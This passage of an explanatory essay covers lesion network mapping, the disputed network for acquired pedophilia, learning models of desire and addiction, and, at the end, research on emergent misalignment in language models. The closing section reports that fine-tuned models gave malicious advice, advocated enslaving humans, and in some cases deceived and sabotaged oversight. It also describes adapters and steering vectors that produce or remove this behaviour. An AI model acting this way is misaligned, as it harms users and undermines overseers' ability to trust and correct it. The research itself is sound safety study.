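1. Researchers trace each patient's lesion onto a standard template of the brain.
2. They take scans of healthy people who were lying at rest. In each healthy person, they average the signal from the traced area over time and correlate it with the signal at every other point in the brain. Two places whose signals rise and fall together have high *functional connectivity*, although no nerve fiber need run directly between them.
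3. They combine the results from all the healthy people and keep the points where the correlation passes a threshold.
4. They lay the patients' maps on top of one another and count how many of the lesions are connected to each point. A common rule is to keep points connected to at least 75 percent of the lesions.
5. They compare these connections with those of control lesions, which caused other symptoms.

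The method uses scans of healthy people's brain activity instead of the patients' own, because patients rarely had such a scan before the injury. It assumes that the patients' brains were connected much like the healthy ones, and that a lesion disturbs the regions that normally work with the damaged spot.

Miller and colleagues followed all five steps, using 1,000 healthy people and 716 control lesions. About 70 percent of the aggression lesions were connected to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, parts of the orbitofrontal cortex and the hippocampus, more strongly than the control lesions were. But the 61 individual maps resembled one another only weakly (average correlation 0.24), so a single circuit was not enough to explain even this one kind of behavior. The team then sorted the lesions into two groups with more consistent connections, one centered on the anterior cingulate cortex,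 on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, and the other on the ventromedial prefrontal cortex.

### The network for acquired pedophilia

*Idiopathic and acquired pedophilia as two distinct disorders* applied the method to 19 published cases, using scans of 100 healthy people. The lesions of 18 of the 19 patients belonged to one network, which included the orbitofrontal cortex on both sides, the right inferior temporal gyrus, and regions near the midline at the back of the brain. The researchers found the same network when they used groups of 25 healthy people.

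This result is weakened by how the researchers mapped the damage. They had the original scans of only two patients. They traced six lesions from published pictures and drew seven from written descriptions, with help from specialists where necessary. The other four patients had a frontotemporal dementia and no distinct lesion, so the team used an average map of the damage in this disease, taken from other studies. Because these four patients shared the same map, their results were bound to match.

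The lesions were also less scattered than their listed locations suggest. Twelve of the 19 patients had damage involving the frontal lobe, and that alone could bring the orbitofrontal cortex into the network. Repeating the analysis with scans of other healthy people tests whether the scans are reliable, but it uses the same lesions. Most importantly, the study doesn't describe a comparison with control lesions. If most frontal lesions have the same connections, we can learn little about sexual behavior from the 95 percent figure.

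To interpret the network, the team looked up which psychological experiments usually activate its regions. The midline regions were associated with understanding other people's thoughts, and the right orbitofrontal cortex with emotion and inhibiting actions. The researchers propose that acquired pedophilia requires a failure of both social understanding and impulse control. They think this makes it less likely that the damage releases a hidden attraction, though they call for more research.

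Their own cases fit this proposal poorly. Moral judgment or social understanding was impaired in nine patients but intact in four, including the schoolteacher, and the reports on the other six did not cover it. Even if self-control and social understanding did both have to fail, an older attraction might still be necessary, because losing those abilities does not by itself make a child attractive.

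The same study pooled 20 brain-imaging experiments on developmental pedophilia, covering 436 people with pedophilia and 449 comparison participants. No brain region differed significantly between the groups at the conservative threshold the researchers had chosen. They concluded that acquired and developmental pedophilia probably have different bases in the brain.

But the pooled analysis required the abnormalities to be in the same place, whereas lesion network mapping requires only that they share connections. The 19 lesions might well not be in the same place either, and the abnormalities in developmental pedophilia might share connections.

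Researchers have also derived networks for mania, according to the encyclopedia entry *Lesion network mapping*, and for religious fundamentalism, according to The Transmitter's *Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool*. Unlike mania, fundamentalist beliefs are held to varying degrees, and a questionnaire can give every patient with a lesion a score. Researchers can test, at each point in the brain, whether patients with stronger connections to that point have higher scores. This method can include patients with unremarkable beliefs, so it avoids the main problem with case reports. For mania, stimulation provides better evidence than any lesion map, because clinicians can move the current and see the patient's mood change.

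### One table of connections

In January 2026, van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues argued in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping* that the method tends to produce similar maps whatever the disease. The Transmitter reports that van den Heuvel had noticed that a published network for psychosis looked like the ones for addiction and depression. He then found much the same map in studies of migraine, insomnia and vertigo.

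The explanation lies in the healthy people's scans. Their average connections form a table, or matrix, with one row for each brain region. A lesion's map is the row for the region it is in. Apart from thresholds, the map for a disease is the average of the rows for the patients' lesions. Every study of this kind uses much the same table.

In a hypothetical brain with three regions, region H is a hub with strong connections to X and Y, which are barely connected to each other. Each region correlates perfectly with itself.

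| Place of the lesion | Connection to H | Connection to X | Connection to Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| X | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Y | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

Suppose a disease damages X in half of the patients and Y in the other half. Averaging the last two rows gives 0.6 for H and 0.55 for each of X and Y, so the map peaks at H even though no patient has damage there. If the lesions were instead scattered at random, with a third in each region, the averages would be 0.73 for H and 0.57 for each of X and Y, and the map would again peak at H. H peaks in both cases because it is the best-connected region in the table, but a researcher could easily report it as the center of the disease's network.

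If a third disease always damages X, its map is the X row of the table (0.6, 1.0 and 0.1). This map looks different, but the table is the same for every disease, so everything in the map that is specific to the disease comes from where the lesions are.

Data from real brains give a similar result. Van den Heuvel and colleagues found that a map made from 20 to 25 scattered lesions, a typical number for such studies, correlated at more than 0.62 with the sum of all the rows. They also took lesions that had disturbed patients' sense of controlling their own actions and replaced them with lesions in random places, repeating this 1,000 times. The typical random map correlated at 0.84 with the original.

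The team then compared 102 published networks. The insula, the anterior cingulate cortex and parts of the frontal cortex appeared in up to 74 percent of the maps. Nine general features of the table, such as how well connected each region is, explained an average of 93 percent of the variation within the maps the team tested.

As a set, the 102 published networks vary too much to be called almost identical, which is how VU Amsterdam's *Fundamental concerns about widely used method for mapping brain disorders* (2026) describes many of them. The average correlation between the networks, ignoring its sign, was 0.40, which leaves room for large differences. The maps can also differ despite the 93 percent figure, because nine features can combine in many ways. But that figure does suggest that the maps contain little beyond the healthy brain's general organization.

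The network for acquired pedophilia differs from the recurring pattern in that its main regions do not include the insula or the anterior cingulate cortex. But most of these lesions were frontal, and lesions that cluster tend to reproduce the network they lie in.

### Replies and proposed tests

Defenders of the method answer that they already knew about the shared pattern and remove it by comparing against control lesions. Shan Siddiqi, a psychiatrist at Harvard, and Michael Fox, one of the method's developers, reanalyzed their own data and concluded that their maps were specific to each condition. In *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method*, Askham (2026) reports Siddiqi's claim that the critics left out the comparison with control lesions. Van den Heuvel replied that no additional test can change the fact that all the networks come from a single table.

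In the three-region brain, each side is right about one of the diseases. Subtracting the map of the random lesions from that of the disease that always damages X leaves a clear pattern (−0.13 for H, 0.43 for X and −0.47 for Y). For the disease that damages X or Y equally often, it leaves almost nothing (−0.13, −0.02 and −0.02). Control lesions can therefore reveal something specific only if the patients' lesions favor certain places or circuits and are not effectively random. However, researchers use the method mainly because patients' lesions are scattered.

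A more exact test is to move the patients' lesions around the brain at random many times and compare the real map with the random ones. Van den Heuvel and colleagues tried this on 78 maps, and 71 did not differ significantly from the random ones. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks*, got more favorable results with a version that preserves each lesion's size and shape and how much the lesions overlap. They generated 10,000 random maps for each condition. Some regions differed significantly from the random maps for visual deficits, memory loss and stuttering, but none did for migraine. None did for 100 artificial lesions or for 100 lesions drawn from a mixture of conditions either, and a sound test should find nothing in those two sets.

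However, the successes include easy cases, such as the map for visual deficits, which pointed to the visual cortex. Doctors could have identified that region without knowing anything about networks. The main text also gives no result of this test for addiction or neglect, two conditions whose maps van den Heuvel and colleagues had criticized. The paper is a preprint from May 2026 and had not yet been peer reviewed.

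Cui and colleagues also propose comparing closely related conditions instead of using a large mixture of control lesions. They tried this with people unaware of their own paralysis and people unaware of their own blindness. After they removed what the two maps had in common, the differences lay mainly in the motor and visual systems. Researchers could apply the same approach to the dispute about acquired pedophilia by comparing patients who have it with people who became hypersexual after a lesion but approached only adults. Any remaining difference might help explain why some patients turn to children, whereas a difference from patients with migraine or stuttering could reflect only disinhibition.

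The dispute remains open. František Váša, a neuroscientist at King's College London who does not use the method, told The Transmitter that the maps looked very similar but not identical, and later said the truth was somewhere between the two camps. Janine Bijsterbosch, who reviewed the critique for the journal, thinks the shared map may itself be meaningful. Van den Heuvel and colleagues reject that reading because the convergence follows from the arithmetic and would also occur with a table unrelated to brains. Researchers continue to use the method, and *A lesion-derived brain network of somatic symptoms for transdiagnostic individual application*, published in July 2026, still calls it well-established.

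Testing whether a network can predict symptoms in new patients would be more convincing than another comparison of maps. Boes recommends this test and says his laboratory often finds that the network helps, but Váša points to a 2020 study in which the method failed to predict people's deficits after a stroke. A different method, *Critical‐Network Lesion‐Symptom Mapping* (September 2026), looks for the set of regions where the amount of damage best predicts how well people perform a task.

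Researchers have linked a brain network to the risk of at least one more common outcome, epilepsy. *Lesion-related epilepsy maps to a common brain network* found that the risk after different types of lesion was related to the lesion's connections with the basal ganglia and cerebellum. To do the same for a new desire, researchers would have to follow many people from the time of their injury, before anyone knew who would change. Such a study would also supply the missing base rate, but for something as rare as acquired pedophilia it would need an enormous number of patients.

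### A local cause without a local store

The case that the schoolteacher's tumor contributed to his behavior rests on what happened when surgeons removed the tumor and when it grew back, so it would hold even if every network map were wrong. His behavior had a local cause in the sense that a change in one part of his brain changed how he behaved.

Even if damage in one place led to a new desire, the desire may not be located there. It can hardly be stored in tissue that a lesion has destroyed, so whatever sustains it must be in the tissue that survived. Pressure from a tumor or current from an electrode leaves many cells alive, so a desire could in principle depend on activity at the site. But the same disturbance can lead to different desires in different people. When doctors raised the stimulation voltage, one man showed them his coins and another his stock-trading records. What each man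 showed them depended on his own memories and interests, and nothing suggests that these were stored around the electrode.

A local cause is also compatible with all four explanations of a new behavior. Damage to the orbitofrontal cortex could release an old want, change how strongly the person responds to something, or disturb the signals the person learns from. A seizure that starts in one small area can cause a belief that then leads to a want. Even a perfect map of the circuit would not show which of these had happened.

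Better evidence that the brain stores a desire in one place would come from a lesion that removed that desire and spared similar ones. RG, the restaurant critic, came close to this. After radiation, he lost his passion for restaurants but kept his interest in art and music. But other people also thought he seemed emotionally blunted, and the radiation may have cut a connection that his passion depended on rather than destroying the place where his brain stored it.

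## How one changed quantity can give a learner a new motive

The timing of a behavior can sometimes show whether a disturbance in the brain released an old want, strengthened it or led the person to learn a new one. A map of the brain cannot show this. A small model with made-up numbers illustrates why.

A learner can do two things, A and B. For the man in the casino, A could be an evening with friends and B an evening at the slot machines. The learner values A at 1.0 and B at 0.4, which are their actual rewards. It does anything it values above a threshold of 0.5, so it does A but not B. Each time it does something, it corrects the value of that action by a tenth of the prediction error, a learning rate of 0.1.

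### Three changes to the same learner

Lowering the threshold to 0.3 models release. The learner now also does B, but it still values B at 0.4 and would pick A if it could have only one.

A change of gain can be modeled by returning the threshold to 0.5 and tripling every value at the moment of acting. A now counts as 3.0 and B as 1.2, so B passes the threshold but A stays ahead.

Tripling every value and cutting the threshold to a third, about 0.17, let exactly the same options through, so the learner does the same things after either change. Someone who records only what a patient does therefore cannot distinguish release from a general rise in gain. To tell them apart, they would also have to find out how strongly the patient feels drawn to each thing. A rise in gain for one option is easier to recognize because it can reverse a preference without any learning. For example, tripling B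 alone takes it to 1.2, above A.

To model a taught want, restore the original threshold and values, and add 0.8 to the prediction error whenever the learner does B. Since B pays 0.4, the error is now

0.4 − V + 0.8 = 1.2 − V

and B's value keeps rising until it nears 1.2. The first choice takes it from 0.4 to 0.48, the second takes it to 0.55, past the threshold, and the fourteenth takes it to 1.02, past A. But at 0.4 the learner would not do B unprompted, so something else has to get it through the first two choices, such as an accident or an invitation.

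| Change | A counts as | B counts as | Threshold | Behavior | After removal of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Does only A | |
| Release | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | Does both, prefers A | Stops doing B at once |
| Gain | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0.5 | Does both, prefers A | Stops doing B at once |
| Altered teaching signal | 1.0 | Rises toward 1.2 | 0.5 | Does both, comes to prefer B | B falls below A after 3 more choices and below the threshold after 20 |

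The first two effects end at once because the stored values never changed. After the third change ends, the learner has to find out that B gives a reward of only 0.4. B's value drops from 1.2 to 1.12, then 1.05, then 0.98, which is below A. The value takes 20 choices of B to fall below 0.5, so the learner keeps choosing B long after it stops preferring B. If something stops the learner from choosing B, B's value stays at 1.2 indefinitely.

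The example leaves out belief-led wants. This learner stores a value for each action and has no picture of the world to reason from.

### Redish's model of addiction

B's value stops at 1.2 because the learner comes to expect the extra 0.8, and the error shrinks to zero. Redish (2004), in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, proposed that addictive drugs prevent this. Cocaine raises dopamine chemically, so the surge comes however well the user predicts the drug. Leaving out delays and later rewards, the error in his model is

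error = the larger of (r − V + D) and D

where r is the ordinary reward and D is the surge that the drug causes. The error can never fall below D.

Suppose r = 0.4 and D = 0.8 as before, but the value of B starts at zero, as for a drug the person has never tried. Choosing B four times raises its value to 0.41. V is then larger than r, so the error stays at 0.8 and each further choice adds 0.08. After 50 choices in total, the value is 0.41 + 46 × 0.08, or about 4.1, whereas under the earlier rule it would have leveled off near 1.2.

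If the surge then disappears, the ordinary rule applies again, and it takes 18 unaided choices for B's value to fall below 1.0. Even after 100 choices with the surge, when B's value is about 8.1, 25 unaided choices are enough to bring it below A's, because larger errors produce larger corrections.

Redish's simulations used a much smaller surge, 0.025 against an ordinary reward of 1.0, so the drug gained its advantage over hundreds of choices. On this account, people first take a drug because it is rewarding, and the compulsion builds later. His learner also chooses each option in proportion to its value instead of using a threshold. If A were worth 1.0 and B 4.1, it would choose B about 80 percent of the time, but if both were worth 4.1, it would choose each half the time. Redish thinks this may explain why vouchers help some people stop using cocaine, and he expects them to work best early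 in the transition to addiction.

### Criticisms of the model

Redish thought it "highly unlikely" that the value of a drug grows without limit, since the body compensates for repeated doses. He tried a version of the model in which each dose weakened the effect of dopamine by 1 percent. The values stayed finite and the results were similar, so the model depends on an error that learning cannot cancel but does not need endless growth.

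Researchers can test this using Kamin's procedure, in which rats fail to learn about a second cue when the first already predicts the outcome. If a drug always produces a positive error, the second cue should gain value anyway. *The Absence of blocking in nicotine high-responders as a possible factor* describes such a test in 134 rats given either food or small infusions of nicotine. The nicotine "high-responders" did learn about the second cue. This only partly supports Redish's rule, which should apply to every animal, although a weaker surge in the other rats might have made the effect too small to detect.

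The model also predicts that experienced users will have two dopamine responses, one to the cue and one to the drug. Redish cites an experiment by Phillips and colleagues that found both in rats trained with cocaine. *Disordered gambling*, a review, describes the evidence from people as less clear. It also points out that the model seems to explain addiction as an effect specific to drugs, although gambling involves similar learning without a drug.

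*Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* suggests that unpredictable rewards could have an effect like Redish's surge, because a gambler can never predict each win and the prediction errors therefore never stop. But if a machine pays 1 on a fifth of its spins and the gambler values a spin at 0.2, the occasional large positive errors and frequent small negative ones average to zero. For the gambler to come to overvalue the machine, something besides uncertainty must push the average error above zero.

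*Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* reports that cocaine ranked low when rats could choose sweetened water instead, although the rats had seemed to value cocaine more when they had to work for each reward. The researchers suspected that cocaine, a stimulant, was making the rats work harder at whatever they were doing. When they made 23 more rats wait ten minutes after each reward so that the stimulation could wear off, the rats worked about equally hard for cocaine and sweetened water. In Redish's model a rat can prefer a large enough alternative to cocaine, so the low ranking counts against the model only if it persists in rats with long experience of the drug.

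Neuroscience News' *How Cocaine Rewires Brain's Reward System* describes a study that found weaker prediction-error signals than usual in people with cocaine addiction, in the orbitofrontal cortex and the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens. This also differs from what a simple reading of Redish's model suggests, since the model adds an error for the drug and leaves other rewards alone. A revision by Dezfouli, Piray and colleagues (2009) fits these results better because it assumes that long-term use makes the reward system less sensitive and raises the level that a reward has to exceed.

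The model also doesn't explain relapse well. Under the ordinary rule, a value decays when the reward stops, but animals that have apparently unlearned a response can quickly take it up again. Redish acknowledges this and thinks a better model would need additional components. He also notes that dopamine neurons slow down much less after a disappointment than they speed up after a surprise. If the learner corrected its values at a rate of 0.02 instead of 0.1 after disappointments, B's value would take 15 choices instead of three to fall from 1.2 to below A's.

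Redish's central claim went without a direct test for at least eleven years. In *Dopamine prediction errors in reward learning and addiction*, Keiflin and Janak (2015) found support for the idea that dopamine errors cause learning about natural rewards, but wrote that no one had explicitly tested this in drug addiction.

### A bodily state that changes a want without learning

In both versions of the taught want, the learner has to do B before its value can change. Hunger does not work this way, since the smell of a bakery becomes more attractive before a hungry person has eaten anything. Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, describe such changes with a factor κ that stands for the present state of the body and brain. Incentive salience is their term for the pull of a cue, or "wanting." In the simpler form of the model,

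pull of the cue = κr + γV

Here r is the learned value of the reward that the cue signals, V is the learned value of whatever comes next, and γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. When κ is 1, the pull equals the learned value. Hunger raises κ for food above 1, and a full meal lowers it below 1. Unlike the tripling in the worked example, κ is specific to an appetite, so a lack of salt makes salt cues more attractive but not sugar cues.

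Multiplication cannot turn a dislike into a want. If the learned value of a salty taste is −1.3 and κ is 5, the result is −6.5, which is worse. Making κ negative would reverse the sign, but it would also make the most disgusting of several solutions the most attractive. For these cases Zhang and colleagues add the logarithm of κ instead:

pull of the cue = r + log κ + γV

If nothing else follows the reward, V is zero, and −1.3 plus the natural logarithm of 5 (about 1.6) gives 0.3. The dislike has become a mild attraction, although the stored value is still −1.3.

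In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) tested this with 12 rats, in the experiment described earlier in which the animals developed a salt appetite for the first time. A metal lever and a sound came before each squirt of salt solution directly into the rat's mouth, a method used because rats would not drink it. A second lever came before sugar water, and a third was followed by nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

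One night the researchers injected the rats with drugs that mimic a severe lack of sodium. The next day they presented the levers without any solution, so the rats could not learn that salt now tasted good. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, sniffed and nibbled it, and pressed it over 1,000 percent more than on any earlier day. Their interest in the sugar lever did not change, and they still ignored the third lever.

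The ordinary learning rule cannot explain this, because every squirt of salt had lowered the lever's value and no new reward had raised it. Later the same day the rats tasted the solution, and this time they liked it. After they had free access to salt for several days, the lever lost much of its attraction, although their last experience of the solution had been pleasant. It kept some attraction, so the pleasant tastes may have given the lever some learned value.

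The experiment shows that the rats' present state changed what attracted them, but not that Zhang and colleagues' formula is right. The rats also began to make facial expressions of pleasure near the end of the lever's appearances, so the appetite increased liking as well as "wanting." The result doesn't rule out reasoning either. An animal that knows the lever signals salt, and can work out that salt would now be good, might approach the lever for that reason, which would be closer to a belief-led want. Zhang and colleagues reply that "wanting" rises when a cue appears and fades when it goes, whereas a plan to get something should last longer. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* shows that a different kind of model, in which a reward is whatever brings the body closer to balance, can also reproduce a state-dependent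 taste for salt.

A change of gain can also outlast its cause if κ stays high. Zhang and colleagues describe rats that had learned to expect sugar after two cues in a row and then received repeated large doses of amphetamine. A month later, neurons in the ventral pallidum, which receives signals from the nucleus accumbens, fired more strongly at the cue closest to the sugar. The neurons did this the first time the cue appeared, without any relearning.

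### Dopamine drugs and learning from gains

Patients who gamble while taking dopamine drugs could have either kind of change. In *Mechanisms underlying dopamine-mediated reward bias in compulsive behaviors*, Voon, Pessiglione and colleagues (2010) fitted a learning model to the choices of people with Parkinson's disease. In susceptible patients, dopamine agonists increased the rate of learning from gains. The drugs also increased prediction-error activity in the striatum, as if the outcomes had been better than expected. Voon and colleagues concluded that these patients may overvalue cues that predict a gain and so prefer them.

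Learning faster from gains than from losses is enough to make the gambler overvalue the slot machine. Suppose again that the machine pays 1 on a fifth of its spins. If the gambler learns from wins and losses at the same rate, he values a spin at 0.2 on average. If he learns from wins at a rate of 0.3 and from losses at 0.1, his estimate settles around 0.43. It does not grow without limit, as it does in Redish's model, but it is still more than twice what the machine pays on average.

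A study of healthy volunteers complicates this picture. In *Dopamine Agonist Increases Risk Taking but Blunts Reward-Related Brain Activity*, Riba, Krämer and colleagues (2008) gave volunteers pramipexole or a placebo before a lottery task. The drug made them take more risks, but their reward system responded less to unexpected large wins. Riba and colleagues suggest that gamblers on the drug seek bigger wins to make up for the weaker response. Healthy volunteers may react differently from susceptible patients, so both findings could be correct.

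*Pavlovian bias in Parkinson's disease* provides evidence for a change of gain. The researchers told patients in advance which responses would earn a reward, so the patients had nothing to learn by trial and error. More impulsive patients still had a stronger bias toward reward, and both medication and stimulation were associated with changes in the bias. These results do not rule out an earlier role for learning, since a patient may have learned to value gambling long before the test.

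Researchers can test for a learned desire more directly in animals by checking whether they come to prefer the place where they received a drug. Plewnia, Masini and Fisone (2024), in *Rewarding properties of L-Dopa in experimental parkinsonism*, found that levodopa had this effect on mice that had lost dopamine cells but not on healthy mice. However, *Effect of Levodopa on Reward and Impulsivity in a Rat Model* reports no such preference in rats with similar damage. The researchers who studied the rats suggest that the exact location of the damage may explain the difference. If so, the same drug might lead some patients to learn a new desire but not others.

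### How well the timing fits the patients

The experiments with short bursts of stimulation most closely match the lowered threshold. The bursts made patients less cautious only on the choice they were making and left them no time to learn anything.

The 73-year-old man's mood rose and fell with his stimulator settings, which fits a change of gain, although the speed of the mood changes alone would fit release equally well. The man whose mania lasted six weeks after his doctors switched off the stimulator fits neither pattern. His case is also not good evidence of a taught want, because the model predicts that a particular choice will persist, not an elevated mood.

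The schoolteacher's case is only suggestive evidence for release or a change of gain, because no one recorded the strength of his urges from week to week. He could have unlearned them over a few weeks after the operation without anyone noticing.

The restaurant critic suddenly lost interest after radiation. This counts against the idea that the value was purely learned, because a learner would need a series of disappointing meals to unlearn it, and there is no sign that the restaurants had become worse.

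Gambling while on dopamine drugs looks more like a taught want, since Bandini and colleagues' two patients took one or two months to stop. But time in the model is measured in choices, not days. If each spin is a choice, a gambler would lose most of the extra value in a single evening. If each casino visit is a choice, a gambler who goes twice a week would need ten weeks to make the 20 choices that bring B below the threshold. The match is weak because almost any recovery time will fit if one can decide afterwards what counts as a choice, and because the doctors were also reducing the drugs during those months.

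The atheist who continued to pray after her attacks of certainty ended may be another example, though a lasting belief would also explain why she kept praying.

### Why a temporary disturbance can leave a lasting want

In the worked example, release and gain had no lasting effect because B's reward was exactly what the learner expected, and the tripling affected only the learner's behavior. If either condition fails, a learner that is still learning can have different values after the disturbance ends.

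Suppose B is worth 0.9, but the learner values it at 0.4 because it has hardly ever tried it. With a threshold of 0.5, it would never discover the mistake. If the threshold falls to 0.3, it tries B, and after three choices its estimate has risen to 0.54. It will then keep choosing B even if the threshold returns to 0.5. In the same way, a person who lost some restraint for a month could discover a pleasure he would otherwise never have tried, and keep it after he recovered.

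A change in gain can have a similar result if it also affects rewards as they arrive. There is some evidence that bodily states do this. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that rats' dopamine neurons normally became less active when the animals tasted salt, but after sodium loss the neurons responded to salt even more strongly than they had to sugar. If tripled gain raised the reward from B from 0.4 to 1.2, the error would be 1.2 − V, as it was when 0.8 was added to the teaching signal. B's stored value would climb toward 1.2 and stay high after the gain returned to normal. A's value would also climb if the learner kept doing A, so B would overtake A only if the learner mainly did B while the gain was raised.

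A learner that had stopped learning before the disturbance would return to its old behavior as soon as the threshold or gain returned to its old value. Continued learning makes a lasting want possible, but it can also remove the want if the learner tries B again and finds it disappointing. People do not always adjust when an outcome loses its value. In an experiment described in Science in the Classroom's *How cocaine addiction can change the brain*, people with cocaine addiction responded more often than others to cues for an outcome that had lost its value, although they responded normally to cues for outcomes that were still valuable.

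A learner who never chooses B cannot correct the value they give it. A man who gambled while taking dopamine drugs and then stayed away from casinos might therefore seem cured while still valuing the slot machines as highly as before. His doctors would have to ask whether he still felt drawn to the machines, or see what happened when he next walked past a casino, because he could have stopped gambling without valuing the machines any less.

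## Small changes that alter motives in artificial learners

The learner in the worked example came to prefer B because one number in its learning rule changed. AI systems also consist of numbers, so the medical cases might seem to warn that a small change could alter what such a system pursues. The argument would run as follows:

1. Local disturbances of the brain give some adults new motives.
2. They do so by altering only a few quantities, such as restraint, gain or a teaching signal.
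3. Artificial learners hold their motives in quantities that are as easy to alter.
4. Therefore, small changes could give artificial learners new motives.

The first premise is true if an old want that has grown stronger or lost its restraint counts as a new motive. If only an entirely new want counts, the evidence from patients is much weaker, and the best support comes from the rats that sought out an electrified rod.

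The second premise is mistaken because a change that is simple to describe can still involve a great many parts. An egg-sized tumor takes up about 50 cubic centimeters, roughly 4 percent of the volume of an adult brain. The same share of a language model with 14 billion *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts, would be more than 500 million parameters. An electrode's current reaches less tissue, but still a vast number of cells and fibers. A single threshold can summarize the current's effect on a patient's caution, much as a single temperature summarizes the motion of all the air in a room, but warming the room still requires changing the motion of a vast number of molecules.

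The third premise is about how artificial learners work, so patients cannot provide evidence for it. Researchers have to test it by altering AI systems. If small changes do alter the systems' motives, the conclusion follows without the medical cases. Researchers can still use those cases to decide what to look for, such as whether a motive appears at once and whether it outlasts its cause.

### Broad harm from narrow training

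Jan Betley and colleagues found the best-known example by accident. In 2025 they *fine-tuned* GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, which means they trained it further on a small, specialized set of examples. The 6,000 examples were requests for programming help, answered with code that had security holes. Afterwards the model gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to programming and advocated enslaving humans. Broad harmful behavior after training on a narrow set of bad examples is now called *emergent misalignment*. *Nature* published the work in 2026.

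In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the experiment with bad advice. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Training on either kind of wrong answer made the model broadly misaligned, but training on correct answers did not. When a user asked a model trained on wrong car advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

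The team got the same effect with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and receives only a score for each. When they gave high scores to wrong answers in one field, the model also became misaligned in other fields. This is the closest parallel among the experiments to a disturbed reward signal in a brain.

Other researchers have reproduced the effect in models that anyone can download. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained four such models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. The models then gave misaligned answers to eight open-ended questions between 17 and 35 percent of the time. After training on good advice from the same fields, no model gave more than one misaligned answer in 240.

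These percentages depend heavily on how researchers measure misalignment. They usually have another language model grade the answers. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues graded 200 answers by hand, and their scores correlated with the model's at only about 0.6. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that researchers who rely on a single rate can mistake a loss of ability for a change in behavior, and that models with similar rates can misbehave in very different ways. It proposes measuring eight behaviors separately and comparing each model with the original and with one trained on harmless examples.

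Most of these tests also record one answer to one question, which is no better proof of a desire than a single impulsive act. It would be better evidence if a model pursued a harmful aim through several steps and by different means. Wang and colleagues found something closer to this in models that had learned to cheat on real programming tasks. These models scored zero on the main misalignment test, but they deceived more often and were more likely to sabotage oversight. The usual questions can therefore miss changes that matter more than a malicious answer.

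### How small the change can be

Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would produce emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues report that they produced it with a *rank-1 adapter* on a single matrix of the model.

A matrix is a table of numbers that transforms the model's internal activity. Ordinary training can change each entry in the table separately. A rank-1 adapter leaves the original matrix, W, alone and adds a second table made from two lists of numbers. The list b has one number for each row, and the list a has one for each column. With a fixed scaling factor s, the entry in row i and column j changes as follows:

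W(i, j) becomes W(i, j) + s × b(i) × a(j)

The adapter in effect measures how closely the incoming activity matches one pattern, a, and pushes the outgoing activity in one direction, b, by a corresponding amount.

Suppose the matrix has 5,000 rows and 14,000 columns. It then has 70 million entries, but the adapter needs only 5,000 + 14,000 = 19,000 numbers. In a model with 14 billion parameters, that is about one number for every 740,000 parameters.

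This is far below the tumor's 4 percent, but it understates how much of the model the adapter changes. The adapter's 19,000 numbers alter all 70 million entries of the matrix, which make up half a percent of the model. Similarly, a clinician adjusts only a few settings on an electrode, but the current affects a great many cells. The adapter's change can also be strong. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment in a 14-billion-parameter model with one rank-1 adapter, using a scaling factor of 256.

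Turner and colleagues also produced 14-billion-parameter models that gave misaligned answers 40 percent of the time and coherent answers 99 percent of the time, though these results may not have come from the smallest adapter.

Training adjusts the numbers in an adapter over thousands of examples until the model reproduces the bad answers. The changes caused by a tumor or a hardware fault are not selected for their effect on behavior. The experiments therefore show that some very small changes can make a model broadly harmful, but not that a random change of the same size is likely to.

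A few bad examples were not enough to cause misalignment either. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad data, misalignment appeared when about a quarter of the health advice was wrong, but it did not appear with code until about three quarters of the code was insecure.

### How easily the change reverses

Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had been trained on insecure code and further trained it on secure code. After 35 steps, or about 120 examples by their count, its misalignment score had dropped to 0.1 percent. Training on correct health advice, which has nothing to do with code, lowered the score to 0.5 percent. On a broader set of tests, however, some harmful behaviors had not fully returned to their original level after 180 steps.

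Rao and colleagues at first got an even faster reversal. They trained a model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. About 40 safe examples were enough to make it behave well, and it kept behaving well through the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the team matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could misalign the recovered model again. The model may have been responding partly to answer length, so it would be worth checking whether a similar length difference helped GPT-4o recover.

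If these models are easy to reverse, they differ from the patient whose gambling takes months to fade. But the two kinds of recovery are hard to compare, because the researchers chose each example to correct the model, while the patient has to unlearn through whatever he happens to experience.

### Steering a model while it runs

Researchers can also change a model's behavior without training it. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called its *activations*. Researchers can add another list, called a *steering vector*, to the activations while the model runs. This doesn't change the model's weights, so the direct effect ends when they stop adding the vector.

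Wang and colleagues looked for useful vectors with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into many directions called features. From 2.1 million features they selected the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after training on bad examples, and steered GPT-4o with each. Ten had especially strong effects on misalignment. The strongest normally becomes active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the team called it the "toxic persona." Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers in the style of a comically evil character, and subtracting it from misaligned models made their answers less harmful.

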